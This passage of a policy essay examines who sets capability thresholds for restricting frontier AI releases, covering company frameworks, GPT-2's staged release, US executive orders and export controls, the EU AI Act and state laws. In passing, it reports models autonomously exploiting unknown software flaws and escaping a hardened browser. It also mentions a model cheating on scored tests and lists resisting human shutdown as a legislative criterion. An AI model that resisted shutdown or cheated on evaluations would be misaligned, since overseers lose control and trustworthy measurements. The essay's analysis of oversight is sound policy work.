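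Anthropic's policy at the time required the stronger ASL-3 protections for any model that had reached a threshold or that the company had not shown to be "sufficiently far below" one. The company also wanted practice, because it expected that a model in the near future might need ASL-3, although it had concluded that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes preparations made in anticipation of such releases, including classifiers for weapons-related requests and more than 100 security controls. One of these controls limits how fast data can leave the company's systems, so that a thief would need longer to copy the weights.

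This precaution had only minor drawbacks. Customers could still buy Opus 4, though the classifiers might sometimes block harmless questions. Anthropic also said it might remove the protections if it later found that the model was below the threshold.

OpenAI's cyber classifications show how the same reasoning separates neighbouring releases. Its Preparedness Framework has two levels: High, for models that significantly increase existing risks of severe harm, and Critical, for models that could create a new kind of threat. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max* places that model below High and reports that the company expected later ones to cross the line soon. *GPT-5.2-Codex* describes the next model as very capable in cybersecurity but still below High. In February 2026 OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex system card*, the company had no "definitive evidence" that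 the model had reached that level but could not rule it out.

So OpenAI treated GPT-5.2-Codex and GPT-5.3-Codex differently because it had become less sure of the newer model, without showing that a dangerous ability had appeared between them. The consequences for customers were again mild. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that automated monitors send high-risk requests to the less capable GPT-5.2, and that the company expected this to affect a very small share of traffic.

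GPT-6 Astra went from a precautionary classification to a confirmed one in less than a month. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 7 August 2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls.

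OpenAI confirmed on 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), that Astra was Critical. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, but OpenAI worried that the model's training data might have contained the answers, so it built a new set of tests from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. While working on these, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it also broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system.

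By OpenAI's assessment, then, the August precaution was right. It was more burdensome than the earlier ones because the framework requires safeguards for Critical models during development, not only before release. Yet two days after the confirmation, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) described Astra as the most capable model the company had broadly deployed. Even the highest classification did not keep the model off the market, though it led to stronger safeguards and limits on access to the most advanced cyber functions.

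A precautionary rule gives developers a reason to test well, since a company with poor tests can rule out little danger and so has to protect models that may be harmless. If officials had to prove danger instead, a company could benefit from testing badly. But nobody can try every attack, so a rule that demands certainty would eventually cover every model. Anthropic faced this difficulty in February 2026, when it determined that Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for AI research but added a caveat about how confidently it could rule this out. Developers and regulators need to say beforehand how much evidence is enough.

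### Warning levels below the main line

For some dangers, no acceptable test can show that a model is above the line. A laboratory cannot ethically let a model try to design and deploy a new biological weapon to find out whether it can. So testers rely on indirect evidence, such as knowledge tests and experiments in which volunteers attempt harmless versions of single steps.

When the evidence is indirect, it is easier to conclude that a model is below the line than above it. Testers need evidence for nearly every step on the way to a weapon to show that a model is above the line, but one missing or doubtful step is enough to conclude that it is below. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had reached its threshold for help with known biological and chemical weapons but not the one for novel weapons. It still took protective measures for both, so its decisions did not follow the threshold.

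Intermediate warning levels would make such decisions more predictable. A developer would divide the path to a weapon into steps and commit to stronger protections when a model makes particular steps much easier. The triggers would be measurable, such as how much faster volunteers finish a laboratory task with the model's help, or how often an expert has to correct the model's plan. Partial evidence would then lead to some added protection, and a developer that wanted to do nothing would have to explain why.

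The main weakness of basing warning levels on single steps of an attack is that a model can make a step easier without becoming more dangerous. If an attack has five steps and amateurs always fail at the fourth, help with the other four may achieve nothing, and a warning level based on those four would bring in protections too early. Warning levels are most useful for the steps that now stop most attackers.

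As METR quotes it, the EU's code of practice requires signatories to define measurable levels of risk for each danger, including at least one level that the model has not yet reached. A developer that follows the code will therefore have written down its next threshold before it has a model to sell that crosses it.

### GPT-2, the early line of 2019

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write fairly convincing paragraphs, but declined to publish the full version. It warned that people might use the model to produce fake news, impersonate others online, and automate abuse, spam and phishing. Over the following nine months it published four versions of increasing size, which it called staged release.

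| Month in 2019 | Parameters (adjustable numbers in the model) |
|---|---|
| February | 124 million |
| May | 355 million |
| August | 774 million |
| November | 1.5 billion |

Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, wrote that academics who work on language reacted mostly negatively to the decision, and that some suspected a bid for publicity. OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse when it published the largest version. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* adds that the feared harms never appeared, probably in part because alternatives were available by then.

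Jack Clark, who helped shape the policy as OpenAI's policy director in 2019 and later co-founded Anthropic, criticised it in *Import AI 375* (2024). He writes that every misuse on OpenAI's list did happen, but mostly years later, with much better models, and with less serious effects than he had expected. He thinks OpenAI pictured attackers as skilled and well funded as itself, when misuse became common only after companies had made the technology very easy to use. OpenAI had tested how convincing the model's news articles were, but had no experiment to support its warning about impersonation.

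Clark also suspects that withholding the model encouraged others to copy it. Withholding it could not have prevented copies for long anyway, because the cost of training fell so quickly. He cites an estimate that GPT-2 cost about $50,000 to train in 2019 and puts the cost five years later at about $250.

The lack of misuse does not by itself show that the decision was wrong, any more than a year without an attack would settle the dispute between 2% and 5%. The fairer criticism is that OpenAI had little evidence at the time. Supporters of the decision can reply that the delay did very little harm and produced some of the missing evidence. Researchers at Cornell University found that 72% of one group of readers judged articles written with GPT-2 credible, compared with 83% for real articles from *The New York Times*, though a person had selected the better GPT-2 samples. Another partner showed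 that extremist groups could adapt the model to write propaganda.

Other developers also cooperated. By August 2019 OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, according to its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*, but nobody had yet published a full-size model. Hugging Face, and a team at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, had adopted staged release for their own models. OpenAI kept to its schedule even after others had published larger models, to give future developers a complete example of staged release. The engineer Chip Huyen, quoted in The Decoder, thought in 2019 that staged release did little for a model so easy to replicate but might set a useful precedent.

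Staged release also let OpenAI compare neighbouring versions. Its *GPT-2 1.5B release* reports that readers gave the largest version's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, the next largest 6.72 and the 355-million-parameter version 6.07. OpenAI was more willing to publish the largest version because the last increase was so small. That is a sensible way to judge what the last version added, but it works only if somebody has also judged the total increase across versions.

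In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, Marcus sees the 2026 Mythos restriction as the same routine, because Anthropic warned of danger and then sold the model with some guardrails added. But Anthropic had much stronger evidence than OpenAI had. The Decoder reports that Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits for flaws in the Firefox browser, while Opus 4.6 had produced two in several hundred attempts. These are Anthropic's own figures, but AISI's independent tests also found a large gain in cyber ability. A later release with safeguards is also what one would expect if Anthropic delayed the release to build them.

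### What acting early costs

Defenders lose the most when a capable cyber model stays off the market, because they need the same abilities as attackers. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw would have let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. Anthropic's partners could use the model to look for such flaws in April, but a small company outside the programme could not. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might also slow or stop legitimate security work, and at launch it opened the model's advanced cyber functions only to a small group of testers.

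Delay can also make the eventual change more abrupt. In a summer 2026 leader carried by Mint, The Economist argues that societies adapt best when AI improves gradually. If regulators held back several generations of models, the few people with access would gain great power, and everyone else would face a sudden jump on release. At AISI's doubling time, holding back all new models for 14 months would mean an eightfold jump in the length of cyber tasks that public models can complete. A 90-day delay would mean a 1.55-fold jump, which gives little reason to avoid short reviews.

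Early rules may also outlast their reasons. Clark compares policy to a ratchet because governments seldom give back powers once they have them. He prefers a few measures that would be useful in any future, such as government monitoring of what models can do. His colleague Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, worries instead that the first government actions on AI are at least a year behind the technology. Both lead a company that such rules would affect. Past forecasts don't consistently support either worry, since OpenAI expected harm too soon in 2019 and AISI's projection of November 2025 turned out too slow.

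### How long a restriction can help

The open-weight lag, the time it takes for a downloadable model to match a leading closed one, limits how long a restriction can help. The Economist says that China's best models, most of them downloadable, are only months behind America's, and that GLM 5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, already matches the best of the previous American generation. It expects Chinese companies to take longer to match Mythos, because they have fewer chips and American companies are making distillation harder. It estimates the time gained at "months, or a year at most".

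That is a magazine's judgement, not a measurement. AISI measured a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, apparently between downloadable and closed models. If the gap is still in that range, a 30-day review takes up between a tenth and a sixth of it, and a 90-day review between three-tenths and a half. After about ten months, a restriction would mainly inconvenience honest customers.

The lag changes the result of the earlier example. Suppose a downloadable model catches up eight months into the one-year restriction, and attackers switch to it at once. If the risk and the cost are spread evenly over the year, the restriction keeps only two-thirds of its benefit but still costs $0.3 billion, so the break-even probability rises from 3% to 4.5%. If officials end the restriction after eight months, the cost falls to $0.2 billion and the break-even probability returns to 3%. In practice,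 some attackers would be unable to run a large downloaded model themselves, so the restriction would lose its effect more gradually.

Holding back a model can lengthen the lag, because rivals cannot distil a model they can't access. But it may also provoke them into copying the model, as Clark thinks happened with GPT-2, though far fewer groups could afford to replicate a leading model in 2026.

Koessler and colleagues warn that if every company counts its rivals' expected models as part of the existing risk, each can call its own contribution small, and all of them will behave recklessly because they expect the others to. Developers sometimes reason this way when they argue that restraint is pointless because a competitor will soon release something similar. Officials can prevent this by comparing a new model only with those already available and applying the same line to every company they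 regulate.

The value of the months gained depends on how defenders use them. If someone patches a flaw in OpenBSD during the restriction and users install the patch, an attacker who later downloads an equally capable model cannot exploit that flaw against them.

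## Who draws the line now

In December 2026, no American official had clear legal authority to stop a company from selling a dangerous AI model to Americans. Officials still influenced releases through export law and requests that companies found hard to refuse. The European Commission had clearer powers.

| Decision-maker | What it may decide | Legal basis | Information | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
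| Developers | Whether their own model has crossed a threshold they wrote | Ownership of the model | Their own tests and customer data | Their boards and, in part, California's attorney general |
| Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) | How much cyber ability makes a model a "covered frontier model" | Executive Order 14409 | Classified tests of models that developers submit | The president |
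| US Commerce Department | Whether a model needs an export licence | Export control law | Government tests, intelligence and tips | The president, Congress and, to a limited extent, the courts |
| European Commission | Whether a model poses systemic risk, and whether to seek its withdrawal | AI Act | Documents it can demand, its own tests and expert alerts | The EU's Court of Justice |
| US state legislatures | Which developers and models their laws cover | State law-making power | Hearings and expert advice | Voters, courts and Congress, which can override state law |

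### Inside the companies

Developers have drawn most of the lines so far. A company needs no legal authority to hold back its own product, and it mostly writes its own rules about who decides.

Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which applied until February 2026, staff wrote up a model's test results. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, then decided whether the model had crossed a threshold. Before a release, they had to inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose some of its directors. They did not need either body's approval. Version 3.0 still leaves the judgement to Anthropic.

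Under version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff conducts the first review and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or someone he appoints then makes the final decision, which the board can reverse. OpenAI's commitments to the attorneys general of Delaware and California, made when it restructured in October 2025, also let the board's Safety and Security Committee halt a release even if the company's own thresholds would allow it.

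In both companies, the person who declares that a model has crossed a threshold is also responsible for revenue. That declaration can delay a product and require spending on safeguards. OpenAI's framework also lets the company relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, so the least careful developer could influence where others draw the line.

Despite this conflict of interest, companies have applied stricter rules to their own models, as Anthropic did with Opus 4 and OpenAI with Astra. But Opus 4 went on sale the same day and Astra two days later. Anthropic gave up much more when it withheld Mythos Preview, though no written threshold required that. These cases show that companies will admit to a dangerous capability when they can keep selling the model, but they provide little evidence about whether companies would obey a threshold that took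 a finished product off the market.

California provides a partial outside check. Under SB 53, large developers must follow the safety frameworks they publish, and the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation. Because each company writes its own framework, the state can enforce a capability threshold only where the company set it.

Outsiders may soon see more of the evidence. The blogger thezvi reports in *AI #197* that OpenAI has agreed to some form of embedded evaluators, meaning outside testers who work inside the company. They could notice weak testing that would not show in a published report. The chief executive will still decide on releases unless the evaluators also get a say.

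### Executive Order 14409, step by step

President Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026, after abandoning a draft in May. That draft would have given the government 90 days with each new model, and an early version would have made the review mandatory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The final text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), makes the scheme voluntary and shortens the review. Trump cited his general authority under the Constitution and federal law without naming a statute.

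Section 3 of the order puts three departments in charge of the scheme:

- the Treasury
- the Defense Department, which the order calls the Department of War, acting through the NSA
- the Department of Homeland Security, acting through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA)

They had 60 days to build a classified process for testing models' cyber abilities and to settle the threshold for a "covered frontier model". They only have to consult the Commerce Department, through its standards institute, NIST. NIST includes CAISI, the testing body that Kessler named as the source of the technical assessment behind the June order. The government therefore relied on different assessors for its first compulsory restriction than the ones it has for its voluntary scheme.

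The NSA Director makes "such a determination" after consulting officials including the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. The wording leaves some doubt about whether the Director determines the threshold or which models meet it. Tom's Hardware reads it as the threshold, which fits the grammar better. A legal analysis, Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity*, reads it as which models qualify. In practice the Director probably controls both, since only the government can apply a secret test.

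The process starts only if the developer asks the government whether a model under development qualifies. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and the two sides can choose those partners together.

The 30 days therefore come before release to partners, and the order sets no limit on the time between that release and general sale. OpenAI first gave GPT-5.6 to partners on 26 June, about 12 days before the reported clearance.

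Section 3(c) rules out reading the scheme as authority for a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". But this clause applies only to that section of the order, so it does not limit what officials can do under export law. The order also creates no rights enforceable against the government, so a developer could not sue based on the clause alone.

Section 3 includes no procedure for officials to follow if they conclude that a covered model is too dangerous to release. The benchmark also measures only cyber ability, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not be covered.

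The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for Congress, lists further problems with the order. Major developers might decline to take part, the criteria might be too narrow, or 30 days might be too short to find the risks. The order doesn't make clear who will do the technical work or how it will be funded. Storing sensitive details about many companies' models in federal systems would also give attackers a valuable target.

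The NSA has strong technical knowledge and access to intelligence about attackers. It also has its own interest in new models, because it gathers foreign intelligence partly by exploiting software flaws, and a new model may find flaws nobody else knows about. The order calls for limits on how the government may use the models it receives, but leaves the details to the framework.

### The unpublished framework

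In August 2026 an official said the administration had finalised its framework for testing AI models (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The White House would not say what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). The framework was still secret on 10 September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

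A month later, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed what outsiders still did not know, including which models the framework covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The second question matters because Britain's AI Security Institute has produced much of the best independent evidence on cyber ability. If American companies could no longer give it early access, other governments and the public would know less about new models.

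Officials could keep the test problems secret while publishing who reviews a model, how long each stage lasts and what a finding means. Those details of the procedure would not help anyone pass the test.

### Commerce's separate power over exports

The Commerce Department's authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and the regulations under it. The department did not have to write a general rule before sending its June letter. Such decisions do not formally depend on the NSA's benchmark or on a finding that a model is "covered." The department could not have relied on the benchmark in June anyway, because the agencies had until 1 August to finish it.

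Export law covers transfers abroad and, in many cases, the release of technology to foreign nationals inside the United States. It gives the department no general power to decide what Americans may buy from an American company. Unlike Anthropic in June, a developer that checked nationality before opening an account could obey such an order and keep its American customers, though it would lose its foreign ones.

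Lawyers also dispute whether letting someone use a model over the internet counts as an export. The weights stay on the developer's machines, and the department long advised cloud companies that renting out computing power was a service rather than an export. It has been moving towards controlling remote use. On 16 November 2026 it issued a rule aimed at Chinese developers who rent restricted chips in overseas data centres, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

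The department can get technical information through CAISI's agreements with developers. OpenAI and Anthropic signed theirs in 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had joined them by June 2026, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. The Congressional Research Service notes that the earlier agreements did not require CAISI to publish anything about its tests.

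Commerce's independence is also in dispute. Lau and colleagues report that House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with Lutnick's family influenced his decisions about chip exports. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure in the most criticized case. The investigation doesn't prove that the holdings influenced him, but it illustrates the risk of letting one cabinet member make these decisions with few formal checks.

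### Whether this amounts to licensing

Critics on the left and right argue that the voluntary scheme and the export power together form a licensing system. The left-leaning Center for American Progress concedes that no single step creates one but argues that the steps together do. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the order a cover for an involuntary "licensing/preapproval regime". It cited as evidence that the public had lost access to Fable 5 and that OpenAI had then limited GPT-5.6.

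A licensing system normally has a requirement to get permission, a penalty for going ahead without it, and a standard for granting it. In June, Anthropic faced the first two directly. OpenAI faced no formal requirement, but it waited for the government's clearance two weeks after Anthropic lost a product. The Center for American Progress infers that OpenAI had noticed the threat, which is plausible but unproven.

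There is no standard for where the line falls, which may leave developers worse off than an ordinary licensing law would. In June, Axios' *AI+ Government* called the administration's approach a "shadow AI policy" of interventions in individual companies without clear rules.

A system set up openly would need a different legal basis. Just Security argues that the president could not have created mandatory licensing without a statute, and that courts would quickly block an attempt. So the current system, if it is one, depends on companies choosing to comply. Their reasons to comply include the risk of national security scrutiny and reputational damage, according to Mondaq's legal analysis.

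Both cases behind the licensing claim date from June, before the government had finished its framework, and officials may have been improvising. If developers have since released strong models without asking permission, "licensing" is no longer the right word. But outsiders can't easily check this, because the government publishes neither the framework nor its clearances.

Some in the industry read the order more favourably. Victoria Espinel, who heads the Business Software Alliance, welcomed it as a "voluntary and phased approach" in TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review*. She was commenting on the order's text, which supports her reading. The critics base their case mainly on what officials did ten days later.

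### The September accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives from six companies signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes four layers of control:

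1. internal controls that monitor models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological threats
2. an internal team that checks the controls
3. an independent outside auditor
4. an independent committee of the board

None of these layers sets a level of ability at which a company must hold back a model. Even if an auditor reports that a company's monitoring works as described, the company can still choose any threshold it likes. The accord is also voluntary, and mentions turning the commitments into law only as something that may make sense "over time".

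At a meeting on 3 December, covered in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies did at least agree to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December. They must have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and they aim to have the board committees meet by then to review compliance. The companies choose and pay the auditors, which gives an auditor some reason to please its client.

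Five days after the accord, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, an interagency group led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Crowell & Moring lists three other leaders, including the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission.

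The Force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, so its report should come in early 2027. When it began work in October, it told AI companies to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Its main tasks are coordination and advice. Trump could not have given it power over releases by announcement, for the same reason he could not create mandatory licensing by executive order.

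### Bills in Congress

Several bills would give a named official the legal power that was missing in June. The table uses the descriptions in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

| Bill | Who would decide | What would trigger action | What could follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce Secretary | An "imminent catastrophic risk" | An order to suspend or restrict development, release or internal use |
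| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security Secretary | Certain catastrophic incidents caused by AI | An order to shut the system down |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Congress, through its definition | Abilities listed in the bill | A ban on release, and a pause in advanced development until a new agency exists |

The FRONTIER Act would extend the Commerce Department's authority beyond exports to the domestic market and even to a developer's internal use of its models. That authority would apply only above a high risk threshold. Lutnick would have had trouble justifying the June order under the act, because a jailbreak that helped find software flaws falls far short of an imminent catastrophe.

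The AI Kill Switch Act would let officials order a shutdown only after a system had caused serious harm. That would help contain a disaster, but officials could not use the power to stop a dangerous release.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar chose capability criteria for their ban on superintelligence. These include the ability to speed up AI research, break into secured systems without authorisation, and keep running when a human tries to shut the model down. Models already break into well-protected networks in tests, so where the line falls depends heavily on whether a model has to meet all the criteria or only some.

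Bipartisan Senate talks on AI safety had stalled by late September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Two weeks earlier, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had been pressing for a vote on their own bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

In November, Democrats won both chambers. Lau and colleagues give the margins as at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Most bills need 60 Senate votes to get past a filibuster, so Democrats will need at least four Republicans. If Trump vetoes a bill and everyone votes, Democrats will need about 31 votes beyond their own in the House and 11 in the Senate to override him.

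Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, hopes for "common ground on addressing catastrophic risk", according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. Lori Trahan, a Democratic House member, is rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without her Republican co-author. Her version would override only state laws less strict than the federal law.

Any bill that has not passed expires when the new Congress begins in January 2027 and must be reintroduced. In early December, lawmakers had not agreed on the core of a law or on whether it should override state rules, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

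### The European Commission

Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission decides whether a developer has rebutted the compute presumption. It can also act on models below the compute threshold, either on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from a scientific panel.

The Commission selects up to 60 experts for the panel, none of whom may have ties to the developers. The panel can issue an alert if a model seems to meet the criteria for systemic risk or poses a concrete, identifiable risk across the EU. The Commission makes the final decision and need not agree with the panel.

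An annex to the Act lists what the Commission must consider:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the compute used in training
- the kinds of input and output, such as text or images
- results on tests of ability, including how autonomous the model is and which tools it can use
- its reach in the European market, which the Act presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users
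- the number of registered end-users

Only some of these concern what the model can do. A mediocre model with very many users could come closer to designation than a stronger one with few. Counting users makes sense for harms that grow with use, but it would be a poor way to identify a model that a single attacker could use to shut down a hospital.

The Commission has much better access to information than the NSA under the voluntary scheme. It can demand documents, ask for access to a model, and test the model itself or appoint experts to do so. Designation does not take a model off sale, but if a serious risk remains, the Commission can ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

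The Commission can update the criteria, though the European Parliament and the member states' governments can block a change. Developers can also challenge its decisions in the EU's Court of Justice. These checks make favouritism harder than under an unpublished American framework, but they do little to make decisions faster.

### California, New York and Illinois

Legislators in the three states wrote the compute test and the revenue limit into law, so no official can add a company to the list because it is out of favour. The drawback is that the definitions are slow to revise. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must advise the legislature every year on whether to update them, but only the legislature can change them.

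These laws mainly require developers to disclose how they manage risk and to report serious incidents. Illinois also requires safety audits, and California passed laws in October 2026 to validate AI auditors, according to Crowell & Moring. A dedicated office in New York's financial regulator will oversee large developers. California's SB 53 gives no official the power to stop a release, so a state can require a company to explain its capability threshold without replacing that threshold with its own.

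Congress could also override the state laws with a federal statute. If that statute set no duties for developers, they would answer to fewer authorities than they do now.

### China's control over its own models

The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, points out that China's government decides which AI products people in the country may use and what those products may say. Under rules from 2023, companies must pass a security assessment and register if they offer the public generative AI that could influence opinion. Much of that assessment concerns political content, so approval is weak evidence of whether a model could carry out a network attack.

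Beijing can also use export law to keep technology at home. In 2020 it added some AI techniques, including personalised recommendation algorithms, to its list of restricted exports, which gave it a say over any sale of TikTok. If a similar restriction on its strongest language models forced Chinese companies to stop publishing downloadable models, the capabilities available to everyone would grow more slowly, and an American restriction on a closed model would stay useful for longer.

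### Who should decide

Trump would leave the decision to the companies. "I think I'm seeing tremendous self-policing," he told reporters on the day of the accord, according to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The best argument for this view is that developers understand their models better than anyone else and can act on a test result the same day. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, replied that the conduct of Nvidia's chief executive shows why companies cannot regulate themselves. Her example concerns the security of chip sales, so it is weak evidence about whether Anthropic or OpenAI would misjudge a model. The conflict of interest inside those companies is a better reason to doubt self-policing.

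OpenAI itself argues that democratic governments should make safety decisions. In a paper published the day Trump signed the order, it called for independent audits and for CAISI to test the most powerful models before release. The Decoder replied that mandatory tests would favour large, well-funded companies and could shut cheap Chinese models out of the American market. That is a fair reason to suspect OpenAI's motives and to exempt small developers, but a company that profits from a release still has no mandate to decide how much risk other people should bear.

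A legislature, however, cannot interpret benchmark results, and if Hoefer's doubts about the agencies' expertise are justified, the government would have to rely on the companies it regulates. Governments can acquire this expertise if they pay for it. Britain's AI Security Institute, a public body, has built difficult tests and published its own findings.

The strongest argument for letting the executive draw the line is that it can act quickly. Commerce restricted Fable 5 three days after its launch, while senators spent months without agreeing on a bill. Even the Center for American Progress accepts a temporary power of this kind, though it also wants mandatory disclosure, court review and a way for Congress to override the executive. Phil Aroneanu, who runs the campaign group Irreplaceable, instead wants to halt all frontier development while Congress writes good laws. But a binding halt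 would itself need a law, which Congress would have to pass quickly.

Quick decisions can also do harm if officials get them wrong. The risk-analysis firm Stratfor warned in *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) that the June limits could slow American companies and help Chinese rivals sell competing models. A 12-day delay gives rivals little time, so the warning applies mainly to long or unpredictable restrictions.

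Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute wants independent audits for all frontier developers. She told the Associated Press that more powerful models are harder to oversee and that their behaviour is getting harder to explain. But auditors need a standard to audit against, and without a public threshold they can confirm only that a company followed its own rules. Audits would be more useful if the law set the standard and someone other than the company appointed the auditors.

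The most serious objection to giving the executive wide discretion is the fear of retaliation. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that government involvement in choosing trusted partners could lead to "weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration. The Center for American Progress imagines officials giving one political party early access to a new model before an election, or delaying a company when the president's family has invested in its competitor. The James Madison Institute worries that an administration able to hold up a developer's revenue could demand concessions, asking first for safety information and later for control over the model's output.

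The best defence of the government against a charge of favouritism is that it limited OpenAI's model too, but that doesn't show how a later administration would act under the same secret rules. Companies can also play favourites, since Anthropic chose its own first partners for Mythos Preview, but government favouritism can affect the whole industry rather than just one company's product.

These arguments support different decision-makers because they concern different parts of the decision. Legislators have the best claim to decide how much risk is acceptable and what happens to a model above the line. A technical agency is better placed to turn that level of risk into a test, using information that developers have to provide. An emergency power for the executive is easier to defend if it expires quickly and applies to every model with the same ability. The EU has come closest to this division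 of labour, although it still relies largely on a compute threshold where it should use capability tests.

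## Giving reasons, hearing challenges and revising the line

Officials with clear authority and good tests can still put a line in the wrong place. Developers, customers and courts can catch the mistake only if they know what the line was meant to prevent and how officials decided that a model had crossed it. De Mooy proposes five questions that a developer, a business customer or a member of Congress should be able to answer about the framework under Executive Order 14409:

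1. What makes a model covered?
2. How long can a review last, and what happens when time runs out?
3. Who decides which organisations get access, and by what criteria?
4. What can a developer do if it believes a decision is wrong?
5. What will the public learn, and when?

These five questions test only the procedure. A government could answer them all and still choose a bad threshold, but outsiders would be much more likely to notice.

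### Publishing the category and the standard of proof

Officials should first publish which kind of ability triggers a restriction and how sure they must be that a model has it. De Mooy also wants an unclassified account of how the NSA Director makes the decision. Hoefer points out that no published standard links CAISI's findings to particular restrictions.

The standard of proof can decide the outcome by itself. Suppose a model is above the line if it completes a certain network attack in more than 10% of attempts, and officials must show this with 95% confidence before restricting it. They can restrict a model that succeeds in 8 of 40 attempts, because its true rate is very probably over 10%. A model that succeeds in 2 of 10 has the same 20% score, but they cannot restrict it, because its true rate could easily be as low as 4%. If the developer had to prove that its model was below 10%,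 both models would be restricted.

There are good security reasons to keep the test problems and detailed results secret. Developers who knew the problems could train their models to fail them. Some problems may involve flaws that nobody has patched yet, and detailed results would show attackers which model to use and which safeguards to attack. The NSA's tests may also reveal how it breaks into foreign systems.

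None of this applies to the category of ability, the standard of proof or the scoring rules. METR's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol showed that the way testers score cheating can completely change the result. If officials kept a choice like that secret, a developer could not tell whether its model had crossed the line or the scorers had made a doubtful decision. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) similarly argues for relying on verifiable evidence rather than faith in institutions.

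### Notice, reasons and a deadline

A developer needs written notice of the decision and enough of the evidence to answer it. De Mooy would let officials black out only narrowly chosen national security details, and would require them to explain how the developer could get the restriction lifted. In June, Anthropic had to work this out in negotiations. Lutnick's letter of 30 June, as quoted by News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026), refers to the "diversion risks now presented" by the two models. Another developer in the same position could learn little from that phrase about what it would have to do.

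Officials also need a deadline and a rule for what happens when it passes. De Mooy wants the model to go on sale by default unless officials invoke a specific legal power and state their grounds. She would limit them to five possible outcomes:

- release
- release with conditions
- limited deployment
- a delay of fixed length while they gather more evidence
- restriction under a named law

Allowing release by default when time runs out gives officials a reason to finish on time, but it could also put a dangerous model on sale because a laboratory was short of staff. That risk is tolerable for a model that customers reach over the internet, because the developer can switch it off later. It is much harder to accept when the developer plans to publish the model's weights, so the default there should be to wait. The time limit should start only when testers have full access, because otherwise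 a developer could use up the time by delivering the model late.

If officials approve some customers and not others, they should publish the criteria. De Mooy says that roughly 100 organisations had access in early August, and that smaller firms and researchers had no way to find out how to qualify.

### Appeal and review dates

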